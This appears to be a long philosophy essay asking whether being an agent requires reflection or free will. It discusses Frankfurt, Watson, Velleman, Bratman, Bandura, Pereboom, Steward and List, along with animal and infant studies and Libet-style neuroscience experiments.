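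Watson's own proposal separates wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may have an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racket, yet see no merit at all in doing so. Watson also contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One thinks that sex is good but that a celibate life is better for him. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work. If each man scored his options, the first might give sex a 4 and abstinence a 7, so he gives up something he values by abstaining. The second would give sex a zero however strong his urges were.

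A person's values, combined with their beliefs about the facts, produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. Watson calls an action unfree when something other than those values moves the person and they cannot get what they most value. He thinks values have a better claim than second-order desires to represent the person, because people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of other values they hold, and would have no point of view if they stepped back from all of them at once.

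But Velleman objected that people can be estranged from particular values of theirs. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to report Jim, who is escaping from slavery. He sets out to do it, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he blames this on weakness. Watson's theory implies that Huck's sympathy got in the way of what he most valued, and Frankfurt's implies much the same if Huck wanted to act on his conscience. Many readers would say that they learn more about who Huck is from the lie than from his judgement. Lecture notes from Pomona College suggest that students look for cases of this kind, in which people would be freer if they acted on the desires they wish they didn't have. Watson conceded in 1987 that people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they don't judge best, like a man who cheerfully plays cards until three in the morning before an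 exam.

In later work Frankfurt relied less on orders of desire and more on wholeheartedness. In 1987 he compared a decisive commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures twice and got the same total can reasonably stop, because they expect any further attempt to agree. In 1992 he explained wholeheartedness as satisfaction with one's own desires, meaning that one has no urge to change them. Satisfaction isn't another desire, so it doesn't start a regress.

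Satisfaction, in Frankfurt's sense, may be too easy to achieve, however. Michael Bratman pointed out that people can lose the urge to change because they are depressed or worn out, and an addict who has merely stopped resisting his craving hasn't made it his own. Frankfurt did require the satisfaction to come from some understanding of oneself, which excludes an addict who is too tired to think about his situation. It is less clear that this requirement excludes one who understands his situation fully and has despaired.

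These are serious problems for anyone who wants to know which desires are most truly a person's own, but they have little bearing on who is an agent. The squash player would be acting if he swung the racket at his opponent, and Huck is acting when he lies.

### Putting off lunch

Charles Taylor's *Responsibility for Self* (1976) takes up Frankfurt's idea and asks how persons evaluate their desires. A hungry man may put off lunch because waiting lets him both swim and eat. He weighs one desire against the other but doesn't think worse of either. Taylor calls this weak evaluation. Strong evaluation classes desires in terms such as noble or base, courageous or cowardly. A soldier who is tempted to run away may refuse because running would be cowardly, even if it wouldn't keep him from anything else he wants.

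Taylor distinguishes the two cases by what creates the conflict. Lunch and the swim conflict only because of circumstances. If the café stayed open all afternoon, the man could have both. No change in circumstances could let the soldier give in to his fear and still be brave, because being brave partly means not giving in.

People can describe the same temptation either way. A man who overeats may feel that his appetite is degrading him, or he may think about his cholesterol and whether he can still climb the stairs. Taylor thinks one description can be truer than the other, and that the one the man accepts partly shapes how he experiences overeating.

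This is a higher standard than Frankfurt's. Frankfurt says that second-order volitions needn't have a moral basis and that a person may form them capriciously. Taylor grants that someone who only weighs has "reflection, evaluation and will", but he thinks such a person lacks depth and could not be a real friend, lover or confidant. That seems harsh on people who are good company but never use words like "noble". It may be fairer to creatures who couldn't grasp such distinctions at all, which is closer to what he has in mind. But Taylor, like Frankfurt, is describing persons. He calls the higher animals "subjects of action and desire", and presumably includes his dog, which he says can't evaluate its desires.

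### "It was my resentment speaking"

Velleman's 1992 paper *What Happens When Someone Acts?* poses a stronger challenge to the view that an agent need not reflect on itself. In one of his examples, he meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Thinking it over later, he realizes that his grievances had hardened over the previous weeks into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened his remarks. His attitudes caused what he said, which seems to be all the causal theory requires, but he might well protest that it was his resentment speaking and not he.

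Speaks (2004), in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, a set of lecture notes, explains what Velleman wanted instead. Velleman didn't accept that agents cause their actions in some way that goes beyond events and mental states, so he needed a mental state that does the agent's job. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. In the fullest kind of action, people review their motives and throw their weight behind some of them.
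2. People can disown any motive that they can review.
3. The state that does the agent's job must therefore be one that never comes up for review, because it drives the reviewing.
4. The desire to act in accordance with reasons fits this description. Someone who asks whether there is a good reason to have that desire is already acting on it.

Velleman uses "reason" to mean a consideration that makes an action intelligible to the person doing it. He thinks the agent takes part in an action when the desire to act on reasons adds its force to some other motive.

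Speaks objects that two different desires seem to fill this role. The desire to act for some reason or other may be one that nobody can lose without ceasing to be an agent, but it doesn't help anyone choose between competing reasons. The desire to act for the best reasons would help with that choice, but people can lose it and still act. For example, a man who knows he should ring the doctor and can't be bothered may still get up and make toast.

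Bratman looked for the answer in plans. Many people have policies about which of their desires to take seriously. A divorced father might decide never to treat his desire to get back at his ex-wife as a reason when they arrange the school holidays, though he may still feel it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman holds that such "self-governing policies" have the "authority to speak for the agent". They settle which desires count as reasons when the person deliberates. They also help to keep a person's life coherent over time, as when the father holds back this summer because of what he decided three years ago. A person can reconsider and drop a policy, unlike the desire Velleman picked out. This makes Bratman's account of how people govern themselves more believable, although it applies only to agents who can plan that far ahead.

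Alfred Mele thought the search was a mistake. In his view, a human agent is just a human being who acts. As the first section noted, he replied that the resentful man does take part, only defectively. He also argued that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do not. Velleman meant only that the desire performs the agent's function, but Mele considered this a metaphor at best.

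Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Alienation*, agrees with Mele about that but, unlike him, rejects the causal theory altogether. She argues that if the theory describes only a chain of states and events, it leaves out the agent, even when the person is content with their motives. Adding another state to the chain wouldn't help. McAdam, in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, similarly observes that Velleman and Bratman treat the missing agent as a problem about deliberation and reflection, and argues that it can be understood differently. If Hornsby is right, such a theory would leave out a dog just as it would a person, so the problem doesn't support the idea that agents must reflect.

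Hornsby also describes a woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office, and buys an evening paper before catching the bus home. The woman isn't expressing deep values or examining her motives, but her actions aren't defective. Velleman's contrast between defective action and action at its finest leaves out cases like hers, which make up most of an ordinary day. Hornsby suggests thinking of agency as a matter of degree. The ideal agent would have self-control, act on considered values, respond to argument, and act wholeheartedly, but it would be remarkable if anyone did all of this at once. The important thing is to have these capacities and use them when the occasion calls for it.

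Mele's argument about agency as such is the stronger one. The resentful man insulted his friend, and the friend would be right to reject an apology in which he claimed he hadn't been involved. Velleman was right that acting on a motive you endorse differs from acting on one you would disown, and that the causal theory alone doesn't explain the difference. Bratman's policies explain much of the difference, but not all of it, because people also endorse things on the spur of the moment. Hornsby's doubt that any single ingredient makes the difference also applies to Bratman's theory.

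### Learning to drive at fifty

Albert Bandura developed the most influential psychological theory of people as agents. He listed four core properties of human agency, which a woman learning to drive at fifty can illustrate.

- **Intentionality.** She intends to pass her test by the summer and has a plan for doing so.
- **Forethought.** She pictures herself visiting her daughter without having to take three buses, and this gets her out to her lesson on wet evenings.
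- **Self-reactiveness.** She sets herself standards, is pleased when she parks well, and is cross with herself when she stalls at a junction.
- **Self-reflectiveness.** She asks herself whether she is capable of learning, whether she is practising the right things, and whether driving matters as much as she thought.

Bandura (2018), in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, leaves intentionality off the list, though he still defines an agent as someone who produces effects intentionally. He says a future state can't cause present behaviour because it doesn't exist yet. The woman goes to the lesson because of how she pictures the visit now. Bandura also calls the ability to reflect on oneself the "most distinctly human core property of agency".

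Bandura uses "reflection" more broadly than Frankfurt does. Bandura includes thinking about one's values and deciding between them when they conflict, which is close to what Frankfurt and Watson had in mind. But he also includes judging one's own abilities, which even a wanton can do. Frankfurt's wanton addict, for example, might consider whether he is still fit enough to climb over the pharmacy wall.

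Bandura explained behaviour by triadic codetermination, in which what goes on inside a person, what the person does, and the environment all influence one another. A learner driver's belief that she can improve makes her practise. Practice makes her a better driver, so her instructor takes her onto busier roads, and coping with those roads strengthens her belief. A learner who expects to fail may instead cancel lessons and drive worse, and her instructor may start grabbing the wheel. Because people's thoughts and standards are among the causes, Bandura held that people help to shape their lives and are not merely products of their surroundings.

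Bandura didn't think this amounted to free will. According to Bay Path University's *Bandura*, a chapter in a psychology textbook, he regarded free will as a "throwback to medieval theology" and preferred to speak of people making causal contributions to the course of their lives. Frankfurt was unimpressed by Roderick Chisholm's view that free agents start chains of events that no earlier event caused. He said Chisholm had given no reason to think that a rabbit moving its leg is less likely than a man to perform such a miracle.

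But Bandura may have rejected the term "free will" more than the idea. He still held that people can control what they do by thinking ahead and holding themselves to standards, which many compatibilists would call free will. He even published a chapter in 2008 with "reconstrual" of free will in its title. So his theory can't settle whether agents need free will, but it shows how a psychologist can study agency in detail without supposing that anything is exempt from ordinary causation.

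### Believing that one can

Bandura called one kind of self-reflection, self-efficacy, the foundation of human agency. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do what a particular task requires. Unlike general self-esteem, it depends on the task, so someone may be confident about chess but not about dancing. Bandura's reason was that people who don't think they can bring about what they want have "little incentive to act", or to keep going when things get difficult.

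In 1998 Alexander Stajkovic and Fred Luthans combined 114 studies of self-efficacy at work, covering 21,616 people. The average correlation between self-efficacy and performance was 0.38, so self-efficacy was associated with about 14% of the variation in performance (0.38 squared). By the standards of psychology, that makes self-efficacy a useful predictor.

A correlation between people's confidence in their ability (self-efficacy) and their performance doesn't show that the confidence improves the performance, because people who are good at their jobs tend to know it. In 2013, Traci Sitzmann and Gillian Yeo combined 38 studies that measured the same people repeatedly. When they compared each person's more confident moments with their less confident ones, the correlation with performance was 0.23, and it fell to 0.06 once they adjusted for the trend over time. With the same adjustment, past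 performance still correlated at 0.30 with later self-efficacy. In these studies, confidence seems to have followed success more than it produced it.

There is better evidence that confidence affects how long people try. In 1986 Daniel Cervone and Philip Peake showed people a number that appeared to be chosen at random, then asked whether they could solve more or fewer puzzles than that. People who got a high number became more confident than those who got a low one, and they worked at the puzzles for longer. The number had nothing to do with their ability, so the difference in confidence probably explains why they persisted longer.

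"Foundation" is still too strong a word if it means that nobody can act without self-efficacy. A tennis beginner may be certain that her next serve will go into the net but serve anyway because her instructor is waiting. Davidson's man who is trying to make ten carbon copies doubts that he is succeeding, but he may still be making them intentionally. Bandura's claim is more plausible if it is about what keeps people going, especially at tasks that take months.

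### A definition or a description

Bandura's definitions of an agent are much less demanding than his list of properties. A page on his website, *Social Cognitive Theory*, says that to be an agent is "to influence the course of events by one's actions", and his 2018 definition also requires the agent to produce the effects intentionally. The rats that pressed a lever less after the food it delivered had made them ill would qualify under the first definition and have a good claim under the second. Neither definition requires the rats to have standards for their lever-pressing or to reflect on how good they are at it.

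He introduced the four properties, by contrast, as properties of human agency. He did think other animals were very different, and wrote that they are "heavily innately programmed for stereotypic survival in a particular habitat". That description doesn't fit rats and crows, which do well in cities all over the world. Even if it were true, it would be a claim about how flexible animals are, and it wouldn't follow that they don't act.

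His own research makes it hard to treat the four properties as conditions that every action must meet. He identified eight ways in which people violate their own moral standards and still think well of themselves. For example, they may give their conduct a harmless name, compare it with something worse, pass responsibility to someone else, or blame the victims. A factory manager who has chemicals dumped in a river may call it "discharge" and feel no guilt. His standards no longer regulate this part of his conduct, but he still plans, gives orders and hides the paperwork. Saying that he is no longer an agent would wrongly excuse him.

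Some animals may be able to reflect a little. In 2001 Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture. After a delay, he often let them choose between a memory test and a smaller, guaranteed reward, but at other times they had to take the test. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they couldn't refuse, which suggests that they could tell whether they remembered. In 2007 Theodore Evans and Michael Beran gave chimpanzees a container in which sweets piled up as long as they left it alone. The chimpanzees played with toys more when the container was within reach than when it wasn't, apparently to distract themselves.

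The monkeys were judging something like their own abilities, as Bandura's learner driver does. The chimpanzees come closer to Frankfurt's idea of resisting a desire, but they may have just wanted more sweets and found a way to get them, which a wanton could also do. Neither experiment shows that the animals cared what kind of desires they had, but they were acting whether or not they cared.

Studies of infants make it look even less plausible that agency requires reflection. In 1969 Carolyn and David Rovee ran a ribbon from the ankles of babies two to three months old to a mobile above the cot, so that the mobile moved when they kicked. These babies soon kicked much more, while babies who watched a mobile that an experimenter moved did not. Bandura held that newborns have no sense of themselves as agents and develop one by discovering that what they do has effects. If agency required reflection,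 infants who could not yet reflect would not be doing anything, so they would have nothing to discover.

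## Must an agent have free will?

Many people who think agents need free will start from the idea that an agent could have acted differently, because something that can only ever do one thing may not seem to be doing anything. A baby who kicks to make a mobile move seems to pass this test, since it seems the baby could have lain still. But nobody holds a baby responsible for kicking, and most philosophers also connect free will very closely with moral responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) notes in its entry on free will.

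Whether agents need free will depends on what free will requires. Derk Pereboom sets the standard so high that probably nobody meets it, but he thinks people still act. Helen Steward thinks even a cow couldn't act unless the future were open in a way that determinism rules out. Christian List sets a much lower standard and thinks free will more or less comes with making choices.

### Acting without deserving blame

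Pereboom uses "free will" to mean the control people would need to deserve blame or praise just for what they did, given that they understood its moral status. He calls this kind of deserving "basic desert". A judge relies on it when she fines a speeding driver because she thinks he deserves it, rather than only to deter others.

Pereboom's main argument against compatibilism, which Caruso (2014) summarises, concerns a man called Plum who kills someone called White for selfish reasons. Plum thinks about what to do, can generally respond to moral reasons, and has no irresistible desire to kill. There are four versions of the story, which differ in why he reasons so selfishly:

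1. Neuroscientists alter his brain just before he decides.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life.
3. His community trained him to reason this way before he was able to resist.
4. He had a normal upbringing, in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

Pereboom thinks Plum clearly doesn't deserve blame in the first case. He finds no difference between any case and the next that could change the verdict, so he concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the fourth, ordinary case either. Michael McKenna starts from the ordinary case instead. He argues that it isn't clear Plum is blameless there, so if the cases really are alike, it isn't clear that the manipulated Plum is blameless either. Pereboom replies that people should start with an open mind about the ordinary case and can then use the manipulation cases to help them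 decide.

He doesn't think indeterminism would help. If earlier events left open whether Plum would decide to kill, nothing about Plum would settle what he decided, so Plum would still lack the control he would need to deserve blame.

None of this implies that Plum does nothing. He weighs his options, decides, and kills White. The only doubtful case is the first, where the neuroscientists may be acting through him, much like the neurologist who moved a patient's arm by reading the patient's intentions. Some critics say Pereboom overlooked this difference between the first case and the others. If they are right, his argument about blame has a gap, but the ordinary Plum is an agent either way.

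The causal theory of action gives the same result. It requires Plum's desires, beliefs and intentions to cause his behaviour in the right way, and they can do so even if something else caused them.

### A room with two doors

Pereboom's view might still seem to make rational decisions impossible. People deliberating between two actions usually believe they could do either. A determinist seems committed to thinking that all but one of their options are closed, and deliberating about closed options looks irrational.

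Pereboom answers that rational deliberation requires two conditions, both compatible with determinism. First, a woman choosing between soup and a sandwich must not be certain which she will have, and she must not believe that anything she treats as settled rules out either choice. Second, she must believe that her deliberation will be effective, so that if she judged the soup best, she would normally have it for that reason. She can believe this and also believe that earlier events have already determined which judgement she will reach.

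The second requirement accounts for an example from Peter van Inwagen. A man in a room with two doors believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. He can deliberate about which handle to try, but it would be odd for him to deliberate about which door to leave by. He isn't certain whether he will leave by the left door, so he meets the first requirement. But he doesn't believe that he would leave by the left door if he judged it best, so he fails the second.

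Some critics reply that a determinist choosing lunch is in the same position as the man in the room, since she also thinks only one option is available and doesn't know which. But the locked door would stay locked whatever the man decided, whereas the determinist would get the sandwich if she chose it. Pereboom's answer therefore seems right. Even if it were wrong, that would show only that determinists deliberate irrationally, and people who deliberate irrationally are still agents.

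### Agents as causes

An older tradition holds that an agent must be free. In 1788 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that a cause, in the strict sense, is a being with the power to produce an effect and the power not to. By this standard, a captain can cause a shipwreck but a storm can't. Reid thought other animals lack this freedom and simply follow their strongest impulse.

Roderick Chisholm revived the idea in 1964. Suppose one man shoots another. Chisholm thought that if earlier events caused the shot, the man couldn't have done anything else, and that if nothing caused it, the shot was a fluke. He proposed instead that the man himself caused it, and that no earlier event caused him to do so. He borrowed an illustration from Aristotle, in which a man moves his hand, the hand moves a staff, and the staff moves a stone. Chisholm realised that this gave people a power that some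 would reserve for God.

Timothy O'Connor's more recent version gives reasons a larger role. Larry's wish for a haircut can make him more likely to choose to visit the barber, but Larry himself, rather than his wish, brings about the choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to this view. C. D. Broad objected in 1952 that it doesn't explain the timing of actions. A man who stands up at noon also existed at 11:59, so the man alone can't explain why he stood up when he did. Defenders of the view can reply that he had a reason to stand at noon, but then they are citing a state of the man as well as the man himself. Randolph Clarke argued that things have their causal powers because of their properties. A stone breaks a window because it is heavy and moving fast, and if people are like stones in this respect, their states cause their actions. Davidson thought that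 saying an agent caused an action explained nothing.

Pereboom is more sympathetic and allows that this kind of causation might give people the control they need to deserve blame, but he thinks it doesn't fit our best physical theories. If physical laws fix the probability of each bodily movement, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the choices of millions of independent agents always matched those probabilities.

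Even if agents are causes in this special sense, it doesn't follow that they need an open future. Clarke points out in *Agency and Incompatibilism* that wind causes ripples on a pond, and that nothing about this kind of causing prevents earlier events from determining it. According to *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025), the philosopher Ned Markosian holds that an action is free if its agent causes it, and that this is compatible with determinism.

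### Settling what was open

Helen Steward's book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) contains the best-known argument that determinism would abolish agency altogether. She applies it to cows as well as people, and a review in Philosophy Now notes that she includes even insects and spiders. In outline, it goes like this:

1. When an agent acts, something is up to it, such as whether it moves its leg.
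2. If something is up to an agent when it acts, the agent settles it at that time.
3. Nothing can settle a matter that is already settled.
4. If determinism is true, everything was settled before there were any agents.
5. So if determinism is true, nothing ever acts.

To settle something, in Steward's sense, is to determine an outcome that was open until then. A cow in a field might or might not walk to the gate, and it settles whether it will when it sets off. Steward (2021), in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, contrasts this with water's power to dissolve salt. People think the salt has to dissolve once it is in the water under the right conditions. An agent's power is "two-way" because the agent can either use it or not in the same circumstances.

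Compatibilists can question each step. Clarke accepts the first step for the sake of argument, but notes that people often say something is up to someone without implying anything about determinism. When he and his wife go for a walk, for example, it is up to her which way they go, because they have agreed that it is.

The second step is harmless if "settle" has a similarly ordinary meaning. Clarke imagines reading about President Kennedy's assassination until he makes up his mind whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. He has then settled whether he believes that Oswald did. This use of the word seems natural, and it doesn't obviously imply that earlier events had left his conclusion open.

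In this ordinary sense, the third step is false if someone can settle in one way what was already settled in another. If determinism is true, conditions at the beginning of the universe guaranteed what Clarke would conclude about Oswald, but his mind wasn't made up until he made it up. The fourth step is true only if "settling" means that earlier conditions guarantee a result. The early universe may have guaranteed that the cow would walk to the gate, but the cow still had to walk there. The conclusion therefore follows only if agents must settle things in Steward's stricter sense, which she has to show.

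In *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, Steward (2014) concedes that specifying when an agent settles something doesn't remove the ambiguity. She also regrets focusing so heavily on compatibilists who accept the causal theory. In *Response to Kim Frost*, she adds that compatibilism can take "far more sophisticated forms" than the one she had attacked.

Steward's defence of the stricter sense is partly psychological. She thinks that as children grow up, they come to think of an agent as something that moves its own body, has some kind of subjective point of view, tries, wants and perceives things, and does things that weren't just the inevitable result of what came before. In 2004 Shaun Nichols reported some evidence for the last of these. He found that young children tended to say that a person who touched the bottom of a box could have done something else, but that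 a ball that fell to the bottom could not. Steward has found this evidence inadequate, because a child who says that the person could have done something else may mean only that the person would have if she had wanted to.

Even if better evidence showed that everyone thinks of agents as Steward says, people might still be wrong about what agency requires. Before anyone knew about atoms, most people probably thought that a solid table had no gaps in it. When physicists found that it is mostly empty space, people concluded that they had been wrong about solidity, not that there were no solid tables. Similarly, if physicists established determinism, it would seem more reasonable for people to conclude that they had been wrong about what it takes for a cow to walk to a gate than to conclude that no cow has ever walked anywhere.

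Steward reasons in the opposite direction. According to an *AJP Book Note* on her book, she first argues that agency is incompatible with determinism and then concludes that determinism is false. It would be surprising if we could learn this by watching animals such as cows, but she denies that physicists have shown determinism to be true. Steward and Law (2023), in *Free Will*, discuss whether the success of astronomy supports determinism. Stephen Law points out that when a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers typically find something else, such as another planet, that explains it. Steward replies that planets are unusually predictable, and that nobody could predict where a $100 bill dropped in St Mark's Square would land, even knowing the wind speed and direction. In her view, the laws of nature constrain what people do but don't determine it.

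The banknote shows that people can't predict everything, but earlier events could still have determined exactly where it would land. Steward is right that this possibility doesn't make determinism true. But her doubts about determinism don't help show that agency would disappear if determinism were true, and Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, also thinks that claim needs a stronger case.

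Indeterminism can make an action look like luck. Two cows could be alike in every detail, with identical pasts and in identical fields, yet one walks to the gate and the other stays put. Nothing about the cows beforehand explains the difference. Stockdale (2024), in *Agency incompatibilism, luck, and intelligibility*, examines Steward's attempt to solve this problem with two-way powers. Steward can say that one cow used its power and the other didn't, but this describes the difference without explaining it. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* raises a related objection to a 2025 paper by Potter and Mitchell, accepting that animals have real causal powers but denying that an open future makes the use of those powers any more up to the animal.

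### The vote that could go only one way

In 1690 John Locke described a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in. He wakes to find a person he has been longing to talk to, and he stays willingly, although he couldn't have left. Someone might object that he could at least have tried the door.

Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" argues that a person can be morally responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise. In John Martin Fischer's later version of Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to vote for Clinton rather than Bush. If Jones shows any sign of considering Bush, Black will trigger a mechanism in Jones's brain that makes him decide to vote for Clinton. Jones never shows such a sign and votes for Clinton for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

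Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Jones seems responsible for his vote, although Black had made sure that he couldn't vote any other way. The example works at least as well against the view that agency requires the ability to do otherwise, since it would be very strange to deny that Jones voted.

The best-known rebuttal comes from Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet, who asked how Black knows when to intervene. Suppose Jones always blushes before he considers voting for Bush, and this time he doesn't blush. If the absence of a blush guarantees that he will vote for Clinton, something has already determined his choice, and an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still choose Bush after Black has decided not to intervene, so he could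 have done otherwise.

Pereboom designed a case to avoid this dilemma. Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. He could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only after paying them more attention, which he can do at any time. Even then, he might decide to cheat. But a neuroscientist has secretly put a device in his brain that will make him cheat if he pays that much attention. Joe never does, so the device stays inactive and he cheats on his own.

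No earlier state of Joe's determined that he would cheat, because he could always have started paying attention a moment later. Doing so would have triggered the device and left him blameless, but he had no idea of that. Pereboom thinks Joe is plainly to blame, even though he had no alternative he could have recognised as a way to avoid blame.

Steward agrees that Frankfurt refuted the principle he attacked, but she thinks Jones still had one alternative that mattered. If Black had intervened, Jones's body would have made the movements of voting, but Black would have been the source of what happened. So it was possible for Jones not to exercise his own power to act, and she thinks this possibility is part of what makes his actual vote an action.

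Compatibilists can accept that Jones wouldn't have been acting if Black had intervened, but it is less clear why this should matter to the actual vote. Jones thinks Clinton is the better candidate, intends to vote accordingly, and marks the ballot. All of this would still be true if something in his past had guaranteed that he would never consider Bush. Steward might say that he wouldn't really be voting in that case, but this again relies on her strict sense of settling.

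### Raising an arm in a committee

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a standard that ordinary people can meet. To have free will, on this account, something must meet three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

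List explains the third condition with a vote in a committee. He intends to vote yes, and he raises his arm. For the intention to be what made the difference, two statements about other situations must be true:

1. If he hadn't had the intention, he wouldn't have raised his arm.
2. If he had had the intention in other similar circumstances, he would also have raised his arm.

Both statements are normally true of his intention. Some brain state has to realise that intention, but the first statement is false of the exact state of every neuron in his brain, which someone might call the real cause. If a single neuron had been in a different state, he would presumably still have intended to vote yes and raised his arm.

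The two statements can also help sort out cases in which something goes wrong. If List's arm had shot up in a spasm, it would have gone up without the intention, so the first statement would be false. The second statement seems to be false of Davidson's climber, who let go of the rope because his own desire unnerved him, since on a calmer day he could have had the same desire and kept his grip.

The condition about alternatives is more controversial. Dennett pointed to Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett thought Luther acted freely even if he really couldn't have done anything else. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but not without abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

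List also argues that anyone who explains behaviour as a choice assumes that the agent had options. Political scientists, for example, explain a vote by saying that the voter could choose between several parties, compared them based on certain preferences, and picked one. Without options, there would be nothing to compare and the explanation would fail. So if such explanations are the best available, List thinks we have good reason to believe the options are real.

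But the explanation may require only that the voter believed the options were open. Van Inwagen's man might consider both doors and walk to the left one because it is nearer. He considered both because he believed that either might open, although one was locked all along. *No Easy Compatibilism* similarly objects that psychology and decision theory require only epistemic possibilities, meaning things that might happen as far as someone knows. According to that paper, List replies that this reading is more complicated than taking the options literally. That is a reason to prefer the literal reading if everything else is equal, but the man in the room shows that the literal reading is sometimes wrong.

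### The same state of mind, two lunches

List has a further reply, which depends on the difference between describing a person's mind and describing their brain. Suppose that a woman is hungry at noon and hasn't decided what to eat, and that this state of mind is compatible with four different brain states:

| Brain state at noon | State of mind at noon | Lunch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hungry and undecided | Soup |
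| 2 | Hungry and undecided | Soup |
| 3 | Hungry and undecided | Sandwich |
| 4 | Hungry and undecided | Sandwich |

Each brain state leads to exactly one lunch, so her choice is determined at the level of the brain, but her state of mind could lead to either lunch. List holds that because choices belong to the level of the mind, she has real alternatives even if physics is deterministic.

*No Easy Compatibilism* answers that the woman is in only one of these brain states. If she is in brain state 1, she will have soup, and it doesn't help her that somebody with the same state of mind but a different brain state would have had a sandwich. The paper compares her to someone playing a video game who seems able to reach either of two outcomes. A player who discovered that the code already running could lead only to the first would be right to think that the second had never been available.

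This objection is based on van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. Nobody has any choice about the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together guarantee everything people do, so nobody has any choice about what they do. Compatibilists traditionally reply that people can be free to do something even if they would have done it only if the past or the laws had been different. List instead says that the argument confuses two levels by raising the question of whether an agent has a choice about facts in physics. *No Easy Compatibilism* replies that this question can make perfect sense. A scientist who presses a button may well have a choice about whether there is an electron in a particle collider.

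The objection is strong if List aims to refute incompatibilism, since he must then explain why the woman's actual brain state shouldn't count. It is much weaker against the claim that she is an agent, because she compared two lunches and had the one she preferred, whether or not the sandwich was ever really available.

### What the cheaper kind of free will covers

List doesn't attribute free will to everything that people can describe as choosing. A thermostat "chooses" whether to turn on the heating, and a chess computer "chooses" the best move, but List thinks it is at least as simple to describe them as mechanisms that follow a rule. This is less convincing for a strong chess program than for a thermostat, because the program's rule may be too complicated for anyone to use, and List says that free will becomes a reasonable attribution when mechanical explanations are infeasible in practice.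 He thinks great apes plausibly have free will, companies arguably do, and AI systems could. Frank Martela goes further and argues that some agents built on language models already have it.

A bacterium probably has no beliefs or desires, so it would not have free will on List's account, but it could still be a minimal agent. Not every kind of agency therefore requires free will. Intentional agency might require it, because List argues that explaining something as an intentional agent means assuming that it has options.

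Addiction is a problem for that idea. List says that people who act out of compulsion don't meet his three conditions. But an addict who goes to get a drug is acting on a desire and a belief, and the explanation of his action has the same form as the explanation of a vote. If explanations of that form always involve real options, the addict has them too, and it is hard to see which condition he fails. If he lacks real options, then people can act intentionally without them. List could say that the addict has a little free will, since he allows that it comes in degrees. Either way, acting intentionally doesn't require the kind of freedom most people would say addiction removes.

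Pereboom and List disagree less than they seem to. They can agree that the woman weighed up her options for lunch, that she would have had the sandwich if she had judged it better, and that this makes her an agent. List calls that capacity free will, whereas Pereboom reserves the term for whatever would make her deserve blame. List doesn't claim that free will in his sense is enough for blame, since he thinks moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought.

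In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people could have free will in a deterministic universe. About 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false, and about 11% thought that there is no free will. The survey didn't ask about agency, but anyone who thinks that people could have free will in a deterministic universe must also think that they could act in one. Most respondents are therefore committed to rejecting Steward's conclusion that acting requires an open future. This doesn't prove her wrong, but it suggests that few of her colleagues find her conclusion obvious.

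### Libet's clock

In 1983 the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published an experiment that many people have taken as evidence against free will. Volunteers with electrodes on their scalps flexed a wrist or their fingers whenever they felt like it. They watched a spot of light that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move.

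When the volunteers hadn't planned ahead, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, roughly 350 milliseconds after the build-up began. Libet concluded that the brain starts such movements unconsciously, although he thought people still had time to stop themselves.

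Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a different explanation in 2012. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down. Schurger and his colleagues suggested that when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, they move when the drift happens to cross a threshold. Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. If each movement follows a chance rise in activity, the average will also rise before the movement, so random drift can look like preparation.

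On this model, the decision to move comes when the activity crosses the threshold, only about 150 milliseconds before the movement. That is close to when Libet's volunteers said they felt the urge. Schurger and his colleagues tested the model by interrupting volunteers with clicks at unpredictable times and asking them to move as fast as they could. The fastest responses tended to follow a build-up that had started before the click. The volunteers couldn't have been preparing for a click they couldn't predict, so their activity probably just happened to be near the threshold.

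Most everyday decisions aren't arbitrary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because people usually have reasons for what they do and when they do it. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked volunteers to choose between pairs of charities. In some trials the choice could determine which charity received $1,000, and in others both charities would get the same amount either way. The usual readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the ones that mattered.

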